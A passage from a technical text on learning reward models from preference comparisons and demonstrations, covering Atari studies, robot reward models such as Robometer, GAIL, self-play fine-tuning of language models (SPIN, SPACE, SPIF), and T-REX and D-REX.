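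Losses from different games are therefore not directly comparable. Ibarz and colleagues compared each game's loss with the minimum set by its share of ties. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where most clips contain no points, the loss and the minimum were both high and close together. In Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest, the loss was 50% to 100% above the minimum.

By this measure Enduro had the worst fit, with a loss more than four times the minimum, yet the policy learned to play it well. Points in Enduro accumulate continuously with the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a single point, and the program that supplied the labels always picked the higher-scoring one. The reward model failed to predict many of these choices, but it did learn that crashes are bad, which was enough to train the policy. To judge a reward model, a trainer should subtract the minimum from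 the loss and also check accuracy on held-out pairs that have a clear winner.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding the same constant $c$ to every observation's reward adds $25c$ to both clips' totals, so the difference between them doesn't change, and neither does any prediction. Comparisons of equally long clips therefore cannot show whether an ordinary observation has a reward of −1, 0 or +1.

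This would be a serious problem in a task that can end early. If every step earned +1, the policy would have a reason to prolong the episode, and if every step earned -1, it would have a reason to finish quickly or die. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* had to collect an extra round of preferences on pairs chosen to determine the constant. In the Atari studies, the agent received no signal when a life or a game ended, so each game became one continuous episode. Adding a constant to the reward then changes the value of all behaviour equally and doesn't affect which actions are best.

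The scale of the rewards is also poorly determined. In principle, it can be inferred from how inconsistently annotators choose. If people choose one kind of clip over another 73% of the time, the best-fitting difference in reward is 1.0, and if they choose it 95% of the time, the difference is 2.9. But if an annotator always picked the better clip, doubling all the rewards would make every correct prediction more confident and lower the loss further, so the final scale would depend on regularisation and the length of training.

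Reinforcement learning, however, is very sensitive to the scale of the reward. Ibarz and colleagues therefore shifted and rescaled the reward model's output every 100,000 agent steps so that it had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the labelled clips. They found 0.05 by trial and error, but it seems reasonable. With their discount factor of 0.99, a steady reward of 0.05 per step is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5 in total. The large-margin loss, which continues during reinforcement learning, pushes the value of the expert's action at least 1 above the values of other actions, and values of around 5 are comparable with that margin. With a standard deviation of 1, a steady reward of one standard deviation per step would be worth 100, and the margin would have little effect.

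Rescaling doesn't correct the relative sizes of different rewards. A comparison of 10 points with 11 gets the same label as a comparison of 10 with 100, so nothing in the loss makes the learned gap larger for the second pair. A person might make more mistakes on the closer pair, which would give the model some information about the size of the gap, but a program that labels by the true score makes no mistakes.

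The reward model has to infer the size of reward differences from chains of comparisons. If a 10-point clip loses to a 40-point clip, and the 40-point clip loses to a 100-point clip, the fitted gaps add up and the 100-point clip ends up farthest from the 10-point clip. Ibarz and colleagues note that this depends on the comparisons happening to include such linked pairs. In Seaquest, their model did not learn how much more valuable it is to collect all the divers and bring them to the surface than to shoot enemies.

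Christiano and colleagues found that people are much more consistent when they compare clips than when they give them numerical scores. They also tested a version in which the reward model learned from the true point total of each clip. In the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the totals varied so widely that they were hard to predict. In Atari, neither was consistently better.

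### Fitting a network to a few thousand pairs

The reward model in the Atari study is a small network that takes the same four stacked frames as the policy, each 84 by 84 pixels. It has four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer before the output. Adding the agent's action as an input did not improve performance.

Even a small network can memorise its training set here. Before reinforcement learning began, Ibarz and colleagues trained on 50,000 batches of 16 pairs, drawn from only 500 human or synthetic labels. The average pair therefore came up about 1,600 times. A network that has memorised the background details of 500 pairs will give arbitrary scores to new frames, and those scores are what the policy then tries to maximise. The team used several precautions:

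- **Held-out data.** They set aside a fraction 1/e of the labels, or 37%, and never trained on them. From the full 6,800 labels, this leaves about 4,300 for training.
- **An adaptive weight penalty.** A term in the loss discourages large network weights. The penalty grows when the loss on held-out pairs is more than 50% above the training loss, and shrinks when the gap is less than 10%.
- **Input noise.** Random noise with an amplitude of 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, makes it harder to recognise a clip by a few exact pixels.
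- **Dropout.** Training randomly switches off some of the network's image channels, so that no prediction can depend on just one of them.
- **A penalty on large rewards.** An extra loss proportional to the square of the output keeps scores near zero unless the labels give a reason for them to be higher or lower.

Holding out more than a third of such expensive data leaves substantially less for training. But the held-out data provides the only direct evidence of overfitting, and the adaptive penalty would not work without it.

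### Starting from the policy's weights

Another way to manage with few labels is to initialize the reward model from the cloned policy. A reward model for Montezuma's Revenge has to distinguish keys, skulls and ladders before it can score them, and it would learn this slowly from 500 comparisons. The cloned policy has already learned from almost 18,000 recorded actions in the same game. If the reward model started with a copy of the policy's weights, with the final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, it would need the labels only to learn what is good. Reward models for language models are usually initialized this way.

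Ibarz and colleagues found that training became unstable when they copied weights from the policy to the reward model, or had the two networks share weights. Starting the reward model from layers trained on ordinary photographs helped slightly in a few games. Their networks were small and had learned from minutes of play, so these results may not carry over to larger ones. One of the 3D game projects discussed later directly tests reusing the policy's weights in the reward model.

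### Robometer, a reward model for many robot tasks

A reward model fitted this way works for only one game, so each new task needs new labels. A more recent approach is to train one large reward model on many tasks and then apply it to new ones without collecting any comparisons for them. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents such a model for robot arms. Given a video and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the table", the model estimates after each frame how much of the task is complete, and this estimate serves as the reward.

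Earlier general models for robots learned only from progress labels. In a successful demonstration of $T$ frames, frame $t$ gets the value $t/T$. But a failed attempt has no obvious progress values. For example, a robot might carry a marker most of the way to a cup and then drop it. It is much easier to judge that this attempt went worse than a successful one, so comparisons let a model learn from such failures.

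The training data consist of just over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, together with videos of people. They include many failed attempts. Nobody labelled the pairs by hand for this purpose. A program builds them in three ways:

- It pairs a successful attempt with a failed one at the same task, or an attempt with a higher recorded score with a lower-scoring one.
- It pairs a video that matches the instruction with a video of some other task.
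- It pairs a video played forwards with a version that runs partly or wholly backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work.

The network starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, a model already trained on images and text. Its loss is the sum of three terms,

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{pref}} + \mathcal L_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal L_{\text{succ}}.$$

For the preference term, the network receives eight frames from each of the two videos and predicts which video better carries out the instruction. The progress term trains the frame-by-frame progress estimate on videos that have a progress value, and the success term trains a prediction of whether the task is finished.

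Robometer's preference term differs from the Bradley-Terry loss because its network examines both videos together and predicts only which is better. That prediction can't serve as a reward for a single attempt, whereas a Bradley-Terry model scores each clip separately, so its scores can be used directly as rewards. Robometer's comparisons improve the reward indirectly, because the same network produces the progress estimate used as the reward. Liang and colleagues also trained a Bradley-Terry version and measured how well each version ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The Bradley-Terry version scored 0.33 and the joint version 0.64.

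The team tested Robometer on videos from scenes absent from its training data, some of which also showed unfamiliar types of robot. It picked the better of two attempts at the same task 82.5% of the time. When the videos showed different tasks, it picked the one that matched the instruction 97.6% of the time. GPT-5 mini scored 55.5% and 65.1%, but it saw only the last frame of each video. The gap between Robometer's two scores suggests that judging how well a robot did a task is still much harder than recognising which task it did.

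Much of the model's performance comes from comparisons. Trained on progress labels alone, the model had a ranking score of about 0.3. Adding comparisons raised it to just over 0.5, and adding the failed attempts raised it to 0.64. Removing the reversed videos lowered it to 0.48, the largest drop from removing any one type of pair. The pretrained network mattered even more, since a transformer without Qwen's training scored 0.01 on the same data.

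Liang and colleagues then used Robometer for reinforcement learning on a real robot arm. They started with π0, a policy pretrained on robot demonstrations, and trained a second, smaller policy to steer it. π0 alone succeeded in 20% of attempts to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table. The reward at each step was Robometer's progress estimate minus 1, or the full estimate on success, which Robometer also detected. The success rate was 85% after 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes. It was 55% with RoboReward, an earlier general model that grades progress from 1 to 5.

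In a harder task, putting toy corn in a pot and then covering it with a lid, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. Each figure comes from 20 trials. The difference in the bowl task could be due to chance, but the difference in the corn task is probably too large for that. The team traced this difference to RoboReward often giving the maximum score when the corn had landed next to the pot, so the policy learned to drop it there. In the bowl task, RoboReward recorded 6 real successes and 45 false ones, while Robometer recorded 18 real successes and no false ones.

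Robometer cannot detect grip or contact force until something visibly goes wrong, and it receives too few frames to track particular events in a very long task. It may also misjudge kinds of failure that were rare in its training data.

### Large Reward Models

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three separate versions of a larger model from the same Qwen family. One estimates progress, another decides whether the task is complete, and the third compares two moments of the same attempt. The training labels come from the order of frames in videos, on the assumption that later frames show more progress.

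The team tested these rewards by improving a cloned policy on simulated tasks that the reward models had not seen:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (cloned policy) | 55.6% |
| Comparison of two moments | 56.6% |
| Task completion | 57.0% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| Progress | 58.9% |
| Sum of all three versions | 55.3% |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

All the gains are small, including the one from the simulator's own reward, so this test could not separate good reward models from mediocre ones well. Wu and colleagues trained only one policy per reward, and the results varied by one to three points between evaluation runs. The progress reward's lead over Robometer is within that range. Comparing two moments was also slow. It took about seven seconds per query, compared with 0.36 seconds for a progress estimate, because the model first writes out its reasoning.

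The contrast with Robometer's increase from 20% to 85% is probably due more to differences in tasks, policies and learning algorithms than to the reward models. General reward models can replace task-specific labels in some settings, but how much they improve a cloned policy varies widely.

### Labels from annotators who disagree

The Bradley-Terry loss treats all labels as if every annotator had the same standards. Large labelling projects use many people, and some may care about speed and others about smooth movement. If 60 annotators prefer clip 1 and 40 prefer clip 2, the best prediction is a 60% chance that an annotator prefers clip 1, and the fitted reward is a compromise that may suit neither group.

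*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single reward model with a *mixture of experts*. Four sub-networks, the experts, each score the clip, and another small network sets the weight of each score based on the clip's content. The weighted average is the reward, and training still uses the Bradley-Terry loss. An extra term keeps the experts' average weights roughly equal, because otherwise one expert soon gets most of the weight.

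With labels from 100 people on simulated walking and running tasks, policies trained on this reward scored six to seven points higher than policies trained on a comparable single model, which averaged 77. With labels from only ten people, the difference was negligible. The mixture was also more robust to labeling errors: when the team reversed an extra 30% of the labels, the mixture kept 88% of its performance and the single model kept 74%. But on a door-opening task, where the annotators largely agreed on what mattered, the mixture's success rate was 75%, compared with 81% for the single model.

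The mixture's weights depend on the clip and not on who labelled it, so it can only represent standards that vary between kinds of clip. When two people disagree about the same pair, it still averages their preferences. Adikari and colleagues preserve the disagreement by fitting a separate reward model to each annotator and training a range of policies that weight these models differently. This requires enough labels from every annotator, and someone still has to choose among the policies.

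## Automatic labels that prefer demonstrations to the policy's own behaviour

The demonstrations that trained the cloned policy can also supply preference labels. If the demonstrator plays better than the clone, people should usually prefer a clip of the demonstrator to a clip of the clone, so a program can label the demonstrator's clip as preferred without asking anyone. A preference label produced this way is an *automatic label*.

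### The rule

Ibarz and colleagues applied the rule once, to the first batch of comparisons:

1. The cloned policy plays, and a program draws $k$ pairs of clips from its runs. The annotator labels them as usual.
2. For each of the $2k$ clips in those pairs, the program draws one 25-step clip at random from the demonstrations.
3. It stores the two clips as a new pair, with the demonstration as the winner.
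4. The reward model trains on all $3k$ labels with the same loss.

With 500 requested labels, the rule adds 1,000 automatic ones, which make up two thirds of the first training set. The annotator then supplies another 6,300 labels during training, so the automatic share falls to about 13% of the final 7,800. At 750 labels an hour, an annotator would have needed 80 minutes to produce 1,000 labels.

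Automatic labels are most useful where requested labels contain little information. In Montezuma's Revenge, most requested pairs are ties, but an automatic label always marks the demonstration clip as better. The demonstration clips also show rooms the clone has never reached, so the reward model has some data on those rooms before the policy gets there.

### Results by game

Ibarz and colleagues ran each game three times with automatic labels and three times without. The automatic labels raised scores in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, the three games chosen because exploration is hard in them. In Private Eye, requested comparisons alone had made the policy worse than pure imitation, but with automatic labels it scored 52,000, more than the 42,500 that the same algorithm reached when trained on the true score. The policy scored 35,000 in Hero, about half the demonstrator's score,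 and 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge, less than a tenth of the demonstrator's.

In most other games the automatic labels made no significant difference. They hurt performance in Breakout, which Ibarz and colleagues attribute to the demonstrations lacking the tunnelling tactic. The policy still averaged 85 points against the demonstrator's 38, but the same algorithm reached 310 when trained on the true score. Breakout scores vary a lot between runs, depending on whether the policy discovers tunnelling, so three runs give only a rough idea of the harm.

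The team also tried asking the annotator to compare pairs of demonstration clips, to show the reward model more of the game, but this did not change performance. Perhaps automatic labels help because they contrast the expert with the cloned policy, rather than because they show more of the game.

All the runs with automatic labels used a *synthetic annotator*, a program that labels the requested pairs by the true score. Nobody tested the rule in these games alongside labels from people, who make mistakes and sometimes have goals other than the score.

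### Is a random demonstration clip better?

The rule assumes that the demonstrator is better than the policy on average, which was true in all nine games at the start of training, even Pong. But a player who is better on average doesn't do better in every 1.7-second clip.

Suppose the demonstrator scores in 30% of clips and the clone in 5%. If a program pairs their clips at random, only the demonstration contains a score in 0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5% of pairs, so the label is right. Only the clone's clip contains one in 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5%, so the label is wrong. In the remaining 68%, the clips are equally good, but the program still records a preference for the demonstration.

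These false preferences do little damage if the demonstrator's plain clips look like the policy's, because similar frames then appear in both preferred and rejected clips. If they look different, the reward model learns to give higher reward to places where the demonstrator spent time. In Montezuma's Revenge those places include later rooms, and a reward for being there could guide exploration even though the game gives no points for it. This may be part of why automatic labels helped in a game that is otherwise very sensitive to labelling errors, but Ibarz and colleagues did not test this explanation.

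Comparing whole trajectories makes it safer to assume that the demonstration is better, because one uneventful moment no longer decides the label. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, label every demonstration as preferred to every run of the cloned policy before they ask a person anything. They run the cloned policy inside a learned model of how the world responds to the robot's actions, so the robot doesn't have to move. As with any longer clip, the label is less specific about which moments were better.

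### When the policy overtakes the demonstrator

The same example shows what would happen if a program kept applying the rule as the policy improved. Take a reward model that can detect only whether a clip contains a score, and let $d$ be the reward of a scoring clip minus that of a plain one. Ties have no effect on $d$. If a share $A$ of pairs favours the scoring clip and a share $B$ favours the plain one, the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals $A/(A+B)$, which gives

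$$d = \ln\frac{A}{B} = \ln\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the demonstrator's scoring rate and $q$ the policy's.

| Policy scores in | Label is right | Label is wrong | Learned reward for scoring, $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of clips | 28.5% | 3.5% | +2.10 |
| 30% of clips | 21% | 21% | 0 |
| 60% of clips | 12% | 42% | −1.25 |

Once the policy scores more often than the demonstrator, the labels penalise scoring, so reinforcement learning would teach the policy to stop scoring.

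Ibarz and colleagues avoid this reversal because they label only the first batch, when the clone is still weak. Those labels do not become less accurate later, but they can still mislead the reward model about behaviour that appears in neither the demonstrations nor the clone's early runs. A ball bouncing around behind the wall in Breakout is probably an example.

### The link to adversarial imitation

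Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the method of Ho and Ermon, reapplies the same preference throughout training. A classifier $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that an action $a$ in situation $s$ came from the learner rather than the expert. It trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log(1 - D(s,a))].$$

The policy then receives $-\log D(s,a)$ as its reward, which is higher when the classifier classifies its behaviour as the expert's. The classifier and policy updates alternate, with new runs each time.

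With enough data, the best classifier's log-odds in favour of the expert equal the logarithm of the expert's probability of producing a piece of behaviour divided by the policy's. In the scoring example, the log-odds are $\ln(p/q)$ for scoring clips and $\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$ for plain ones, and they differ by exactly $d$. A reward model fitted to automatic labels therefore learns the same quantity as a GAIL classifier in this example.

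Because GAIL updates its classifier continually, the signal fades as $q$ approaches $p$. When the two are equal, the classifier can do no better than 50% accuracy and the signal vanishes. The learned reward helps the policy match the expert but, as *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) notes, might not correspond to a true reward.

Up to that limit, GAIL can work very well. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data Ho and Ermon tried, while cloning never got past 60% of the expert's performance. But cloning needed less data on a simple reaching task, and GAIL needed about as much trial and error as it had taken to train the expert on the true reward. Ho and Ermon expected GAIL to learn much faster if it started from a cloned policy.

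A requested label records which of two pieces of behaviour is preferred, regardless of who produced them, and the classifier lacks this information. Of 100 automatic pairs from the last row of the table, 12 favour scoring and 42 count against it. Adding 60 requested labels that all favour scoring makes it 72 for and 42 against, and $d$ rises from −1.25 to +0.54. Ibarz and colleagues used both kinds of label in Pong, and their policy won by 19 points on average, although its demonstrator usually lost.

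Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, correct the labels without asking anyone. They point out that an improving policy sometimes succeeds, so the classifier should treat its behaviour as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. If a share η of that behaviour is successful, the loss becomes

$$\eta\,L_{\text{success}}(\text{expert}) + \left[\,L_{\text{failure}}(\text{policy}) - \eta\,L_{\text{failure}}(\text{expert})\,\right].$$

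$L_{\text{success}}$ is the average loss from calling the clips successes, and $L_{\text{failure}}$ is the average loss from calling them failures. The bracket is the loss from calling everything the policy did a failure, minus an estimate, based on the expert's clips, of how much of that loss came from successes. With η = 0.4, the amount subtracted is the loss from 40 successful clips in every 100. This method outperformed a strengthened version of GAIL by a large margin on tasks that included robot manipulation from camera images. But the formula needs a value for η, and the true share of successes changes as the policy learns.

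### Visual marks of human play

A reward model can fit every automatic label without learning the task if something on the screen shows who is playing. The misaligned score patches that ruined the Atari agent's play would have shown this perfectly. Movement is a subtler clue, because the agent takes some random actions to explore, so its character may jitter in a way that a person's doesn't. Such clues don't help the reward model fit the labels on requested pairs, because both clips come from the policy.

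*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) found that GAIL's classifiers exploit features unrelated to the task and that this lowers performance. Early in training, a classifier can tell a clumsy policy from an expert either by skill or by unrelated features, such as lighting in Xu and Denil's example. As the policy becomes more skilful, only the unrelated features still separate the two, so the classifier relies on them more. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) adds that trainers commonly pool demonstrations from several sources into one dataset, which can also create such false associations.

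The Atari reward models seem mostly to have avoided this problem. Ibarz and colleagues found that the rewards learned from synthetic and automatic labels agreed reasonably well with the true score in most games, especially over stretches of 1,000 steps. But those models had also trained on thousands of requested labels, which may have corrected an early bias. A more direct check would be to train a reward model on automatic labels alone and test it on requested pairs that have a clear winner. Accuracy near 50% would mean that the model had learned to tell demonstrations from the policy's behaviour, but little about which behaviour is better.

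### Self-play fine-tuning of language models

For a language model, a demonstration is a reference answer to a prompt, and the policy's behaviour is its own answer to the same prompt. The comparison is fairer than in Atari, where the two clips can come from quite different parts of the game.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, turned the preference for demonstrations into a complete training method called SPIN. In each round the current model answers every prompt, and a new copy trains to prefer the reference answer $y$ to the model's own answer $y'$:

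$$\text{loss} = \ln\left(1 + e^{-[R(y) - R(y')]}\right), \qquad R(y) = \lambda \ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, with λ setting the scale. SPIN has no separate reward model, because the reward of an answer is how much more probable it is under the new model than under the old one. At the start of a round the two models are identical, so both rewards are zero and the loss is ln 2 = 0.693. If λ = 1 and the new model doubles the probability of the reference answer and halves the probability of its own answer, the loss falls to 0.223.

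One of their examples is a question about how people in Southampton commute. The model's first answer gave exact percentages that it had probably made up, while the reference answer said current data were unavailable and described the options in general terms. After one round, the model no longer gave percentages.

Chen and colleagues started from a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B that had already trained on the reference answers. They used 50,000 prompts and measured the average score on six benchmarks:

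| Stage | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Before SPIN | 58.14 | |
| Round 1 | 60.80 | 2.66 |
| Round 2 | 62.12 | 1.32 |
| Round 3 | 62.97 | 0.85 |
| Round 4 | 63.16 | 0.19 |

Further supervised fine-tuning on the full set of 200,000 conversations gained at most about one point. Training longer on the first round's answers did not match round 2 either, so the model needed new answers of its own to compare with the references. By round 2, SPIN had also overtaken a model that started from the same point and trained on about 62,000 preference labels from GPT-4.

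OpenAI's models wrote the reference answers, although Chen and colleagues present their method as improvement without help from a stronger model. The demonstrator was therefore much stronger than the learner, which is when the rule works best.

### Why the gains stop

Chen and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, each round changes the model's probabilities according to

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}\right)^{1/\lambda},$$

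where $p_{\text{data}}$ describes the reference answers. Suppose the references use a good style of answer 40% of the time and the model uses it 10% of the time. With λ = 2, the model's share goes from 10% to 21%, 30%, 35% and 37% in four rounds. It approaches 40% and never passes it, even if using the good style every time would be best. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of reference answers puts a ceiling on the method.

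Training can also become unstable before it reaches the ceiling. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *SPACE* that if the model's answer is identical to the reference, the two rewards cancel and the loss is the same whatever change is made to the model. When they ran SPIN on the original Mistral-7B, the average over ten benchmarks rose from 48.42 to a peak of 49.33 in the third round and ended at 48.57 in the fifth. Most of the drop straight after the peak came from a single mathematics benchmark, so the evidence for a general decline is fairly weak.

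Their own method, also called SPACE, scores the two answers separately:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma(R(y)) - \ln\left(1 - \sigma(R(y'))\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function and λ = 1. This is GAIL's classifier loss applied to answers. If the two answers are identical, the loss is smallest at $R = 0$, which keeps the model where it is. SPACE reached 50.18 after one round and 52.43 after five, with most of the gain in the first two.

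Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, prove the connection between SPIN and adversarial imitation. They also point out that for some prompts the reference is no better than the model's own answer, or is partly worse, so a label that prefers the reference is misleading. Their variant, SPIF, limits the harm from such labels by training towards fixed rewards of +0.5 for references and −0.5 for the model's answers, so that no pair can push the rewards apart without limit.

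They compared the methods on three models, using 50,000 conversations from the same collection that Chen and colleagues used. These are averages over four benchmarks, with three rounds for each self-play method:

| Model | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
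| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 74.0 |

SPIN was hardly better than ordinary supervised fine-tuning on any of them. SPIF did better, but it gained only 1.1 points on the strongest model, compared with 3.4 on Qwen3-4B. The stronger model may have had less to learn from the references, but its higher starting scores also left less room for improvement. When Li and colleagues ran SPIF for six rounds on Qwen3-4B, the gains levelled off after the third.

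### Learning a reward for reasoning from demonstrations

Other recent methods use demonstrations to obtain a reward and then run full reinforcement learning with it. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) derives the reward from the fine-tuned model itself, so the model can train on prompts that have no reference answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a reasoning model against a critic that tries to distinguish the model's answers from an expert's. The model and the critic both reason before they answer and learn by reinforcement learning, and the method doesn't need a program to check whether an answer is correct.

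*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changes the labels. Its classifier learns from an expert's written-out reasoning, but the model's reasoning is also labelled positive when it reaches the same final answer as the expert's. The model is therefore no longer penalised for reaching that answer through different reasoning. This requires final answers that a program can compare, so it suits mathematics better than open-ended writing.

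## Automatic labels that rank the policy's own rollouts

A rule that always ranks the demonstration higher cannot compare two of the policy's own runs, or rollouts. Annotators spend most of their time on such pairs, and two newer rules label them automatically. *Noise ranking* deliberately makes the cloned policy worse and ranks the less damaged run higher. *Progress ranking* measures how far each run advanced through the stages of a demonstration and ranks the one that advanced further higher.

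### T-REX, which needs a ranking

Noise ranking grew out of T-REX, a method that relies on someone to rank the demonstrations. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) starts with about a dozen attempts at a task, sorted from worst to best. A program draws one clip from each of two attempts and labels the clip from the higher-ranked attempt as preferred. The reward model trains on these labels with the Bradley-Terry loss, and reinforcement learning then maximises its output without any further labels. The hope is that a network that scores mediocre play above bad play will also score excellent play above mediocre play, even though its training data contains no excellent play.

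In the Atari tests, the demonstrators were partially trained programs, and the true score determined the ranking of their demonstrations. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games, with 221 points against 32 in Breakout and 587 against 84 in Enduro. In Hero it scored zero, against 13,235 for the best demonstration. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance. With demonstrations from human novices, T-REX beat the best demonstration in three games but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms. Pac-Man.

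The ranking doesn't have to be perfect. On a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. Brown and colleagues paid crowd workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations and labeled each pair with the most common of six answers. These labels agreed with the true score on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

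On the simulated robots, the team also replaced the ranking with one based on time. The demonstrator was a program that was still learning, and its later attempts were ranked above its earlier ones. This worked about as well as the true ranking in most cases. It needs no annotator, but it requires recordings of a learner that improves.

### D-REX, which ranks by noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* introduced D-REX, which creates its own ranked attempts from demonstrations of similar quality:

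1. Clone the demonstrator.
2. Choose several noise levels ε. The Atari experiments used 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.
3. Run the clone 20 times at each level. At every step, it takes a random action with probability ε and its own choice otherwise.
4. For any two runs at different levels, prefer the less noisy one.
5. Fit a reward model to these labels as in T-REX, and train a policy on it.

The five levels form 10 pairs, and each pair of levels allows 20 × 20 = 400 comparisons, so 100 runs yield 4,000 labelled pairs. An annotator labelling 750 pairs an hour would need more than five hours to label as many.

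The labels are informative because noise changes how often some features of a run occur but not others. A feature that becomes more common as noise increases is probably bad, and one that is equally common at every noise level is probably irrelevant. In Seaquest, the reward model learned to give a large penalty when the submarine was about to hit an enemy.

A simple calculation supports the assumption that noise makes play worse. Suppose the clone chooses the best action with probability β, and there are enough actions that a random one is almost never the best. In a run of $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong actions is

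$$T\,[\,1 - \beta(1-\varepsilon)\,].$$

With β = 0.6 and 900 steps, the clone makes 360 wrong choices without noise, 630 at 50% noise and 900 at 100%. The number of mistakes rises steadily with noise, but play quality may not fall steadily, because some mistakes do far more harm than others.

### When it can beat the demonstrator

The D-REX study also gives a condition under which a policy trained on a learned reward must outperform the demonstrations on average. It assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The condition is

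$$J(\pi^*) - J(\text{demonstrations}) > d + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the best possible policy π\*. On the right, $e$ is the learned reward's largest error in any situation, and $d$ is the largest difference between the new policy and π\* in how often any feature occurs, with later steps discounted.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.01. The last term is then 2 × 0.01/0.01 = 2. If the best policy earns 100 in total and the demonstrator earns 95, the new policy is certain to do better as long as $d$ is below 3. If the demonstrator earns 99, the condition cannot hold. A weak demonstrator is therefore easier to beat, provided the clone still produces useful labels. Nobody can check the condition in a real task, because that would require knowing the true reward.

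Ranked pairs help reduce $e$. In an idealised model where each correct comparison rules out half of the remaining wrong reward functions, seven comparisons eliminate 99% of them. Labels made by adding noise to the policy are much less efficient, because thousands of them repeat the same contrast between careful and erratic play.

The table compares D-REX with the demonstrations and the clone on two simulated robots and seven Atari games. The demonstrators were again partly trained programs.

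| Task | Best demonstration | Clone's average | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged robot) | 188 | −116 | 973 |
| Beamrider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 |

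These results are also the best of three training runs. The Q\*bert score comes from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, and the Hopper scores varied enormously between runs. In Pong, D-REX turned a winning clone into a losing policy, and a plain reward of +1 for every step of play would have worked better.

The demonstrators were also easy to beat. The best Seaquest demonstration scored about 1% of the average score of the human in Ibarz and colleagues' recordings. D-REX can clearly improve on poor play in games where a partly trained program already scores points, but these experiments include no game as hard to explore as Montezuma's Revenge.

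### Does less noise always mean better play?

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, added increasing noise to trained policies in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks and measured how performance fell. The curves were S-shaped, with flat stretches and a steep drop at a noise level that differed between tasks.

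D-REX's labels contain only the order of the noise levels, so its reward model cannot learn this shape. For three runs at increasing noise levels, Chen and colleagues prove that the loss pushes the middle run's total reward to exactly halfway between the other two. A run at 1% noise is therefore pushed halfway between runs at 0% and 100%, just as a run at 50% would be, although a policy with 1% noise plays almost normally.

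Their alternative first learns a rough reward by adversarial imitation and uses it to estimate how performance falls as noise increases. It then fits an S-shaped curve to these estimates and trains a new reward model to match the curve. On three simulated robots, the resulting rewards correlated with the true reward at about 0.95, compared with about 0.75 for D-REX. The policies improved on the demonstrations by 141% to 192%, compared with 39% to 89% for D-REX.

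The flat stretches also produce misleading labels. If a policy scores nothing once half its actions are random, the 50%, 75% and 100% levels are equally bad. Three of the ten pairs of levels then have no real difference in score, but the program still records a preference for each. The reward model can fit these labels by detecting jerky movement, and would then reward smoothness whether or not it helps.

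In *Imitating the Imperfect*, a November 2026 paper on learning from demonstrators of mixed skill, Pan, Lu and colleagues question the ranking itself, arguing that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains. This is plausible. A cloned robot arm that has jammed against the edge of a bin may stay there for the rest of the run, and a few random movements could free it, making the noisier run better. But they did not measure how noise affects performance, and their experiments do not include D-REX. In the tasks where others have measured this, performance fell almost steadily, so the criticism about uneven spacing is better supported.

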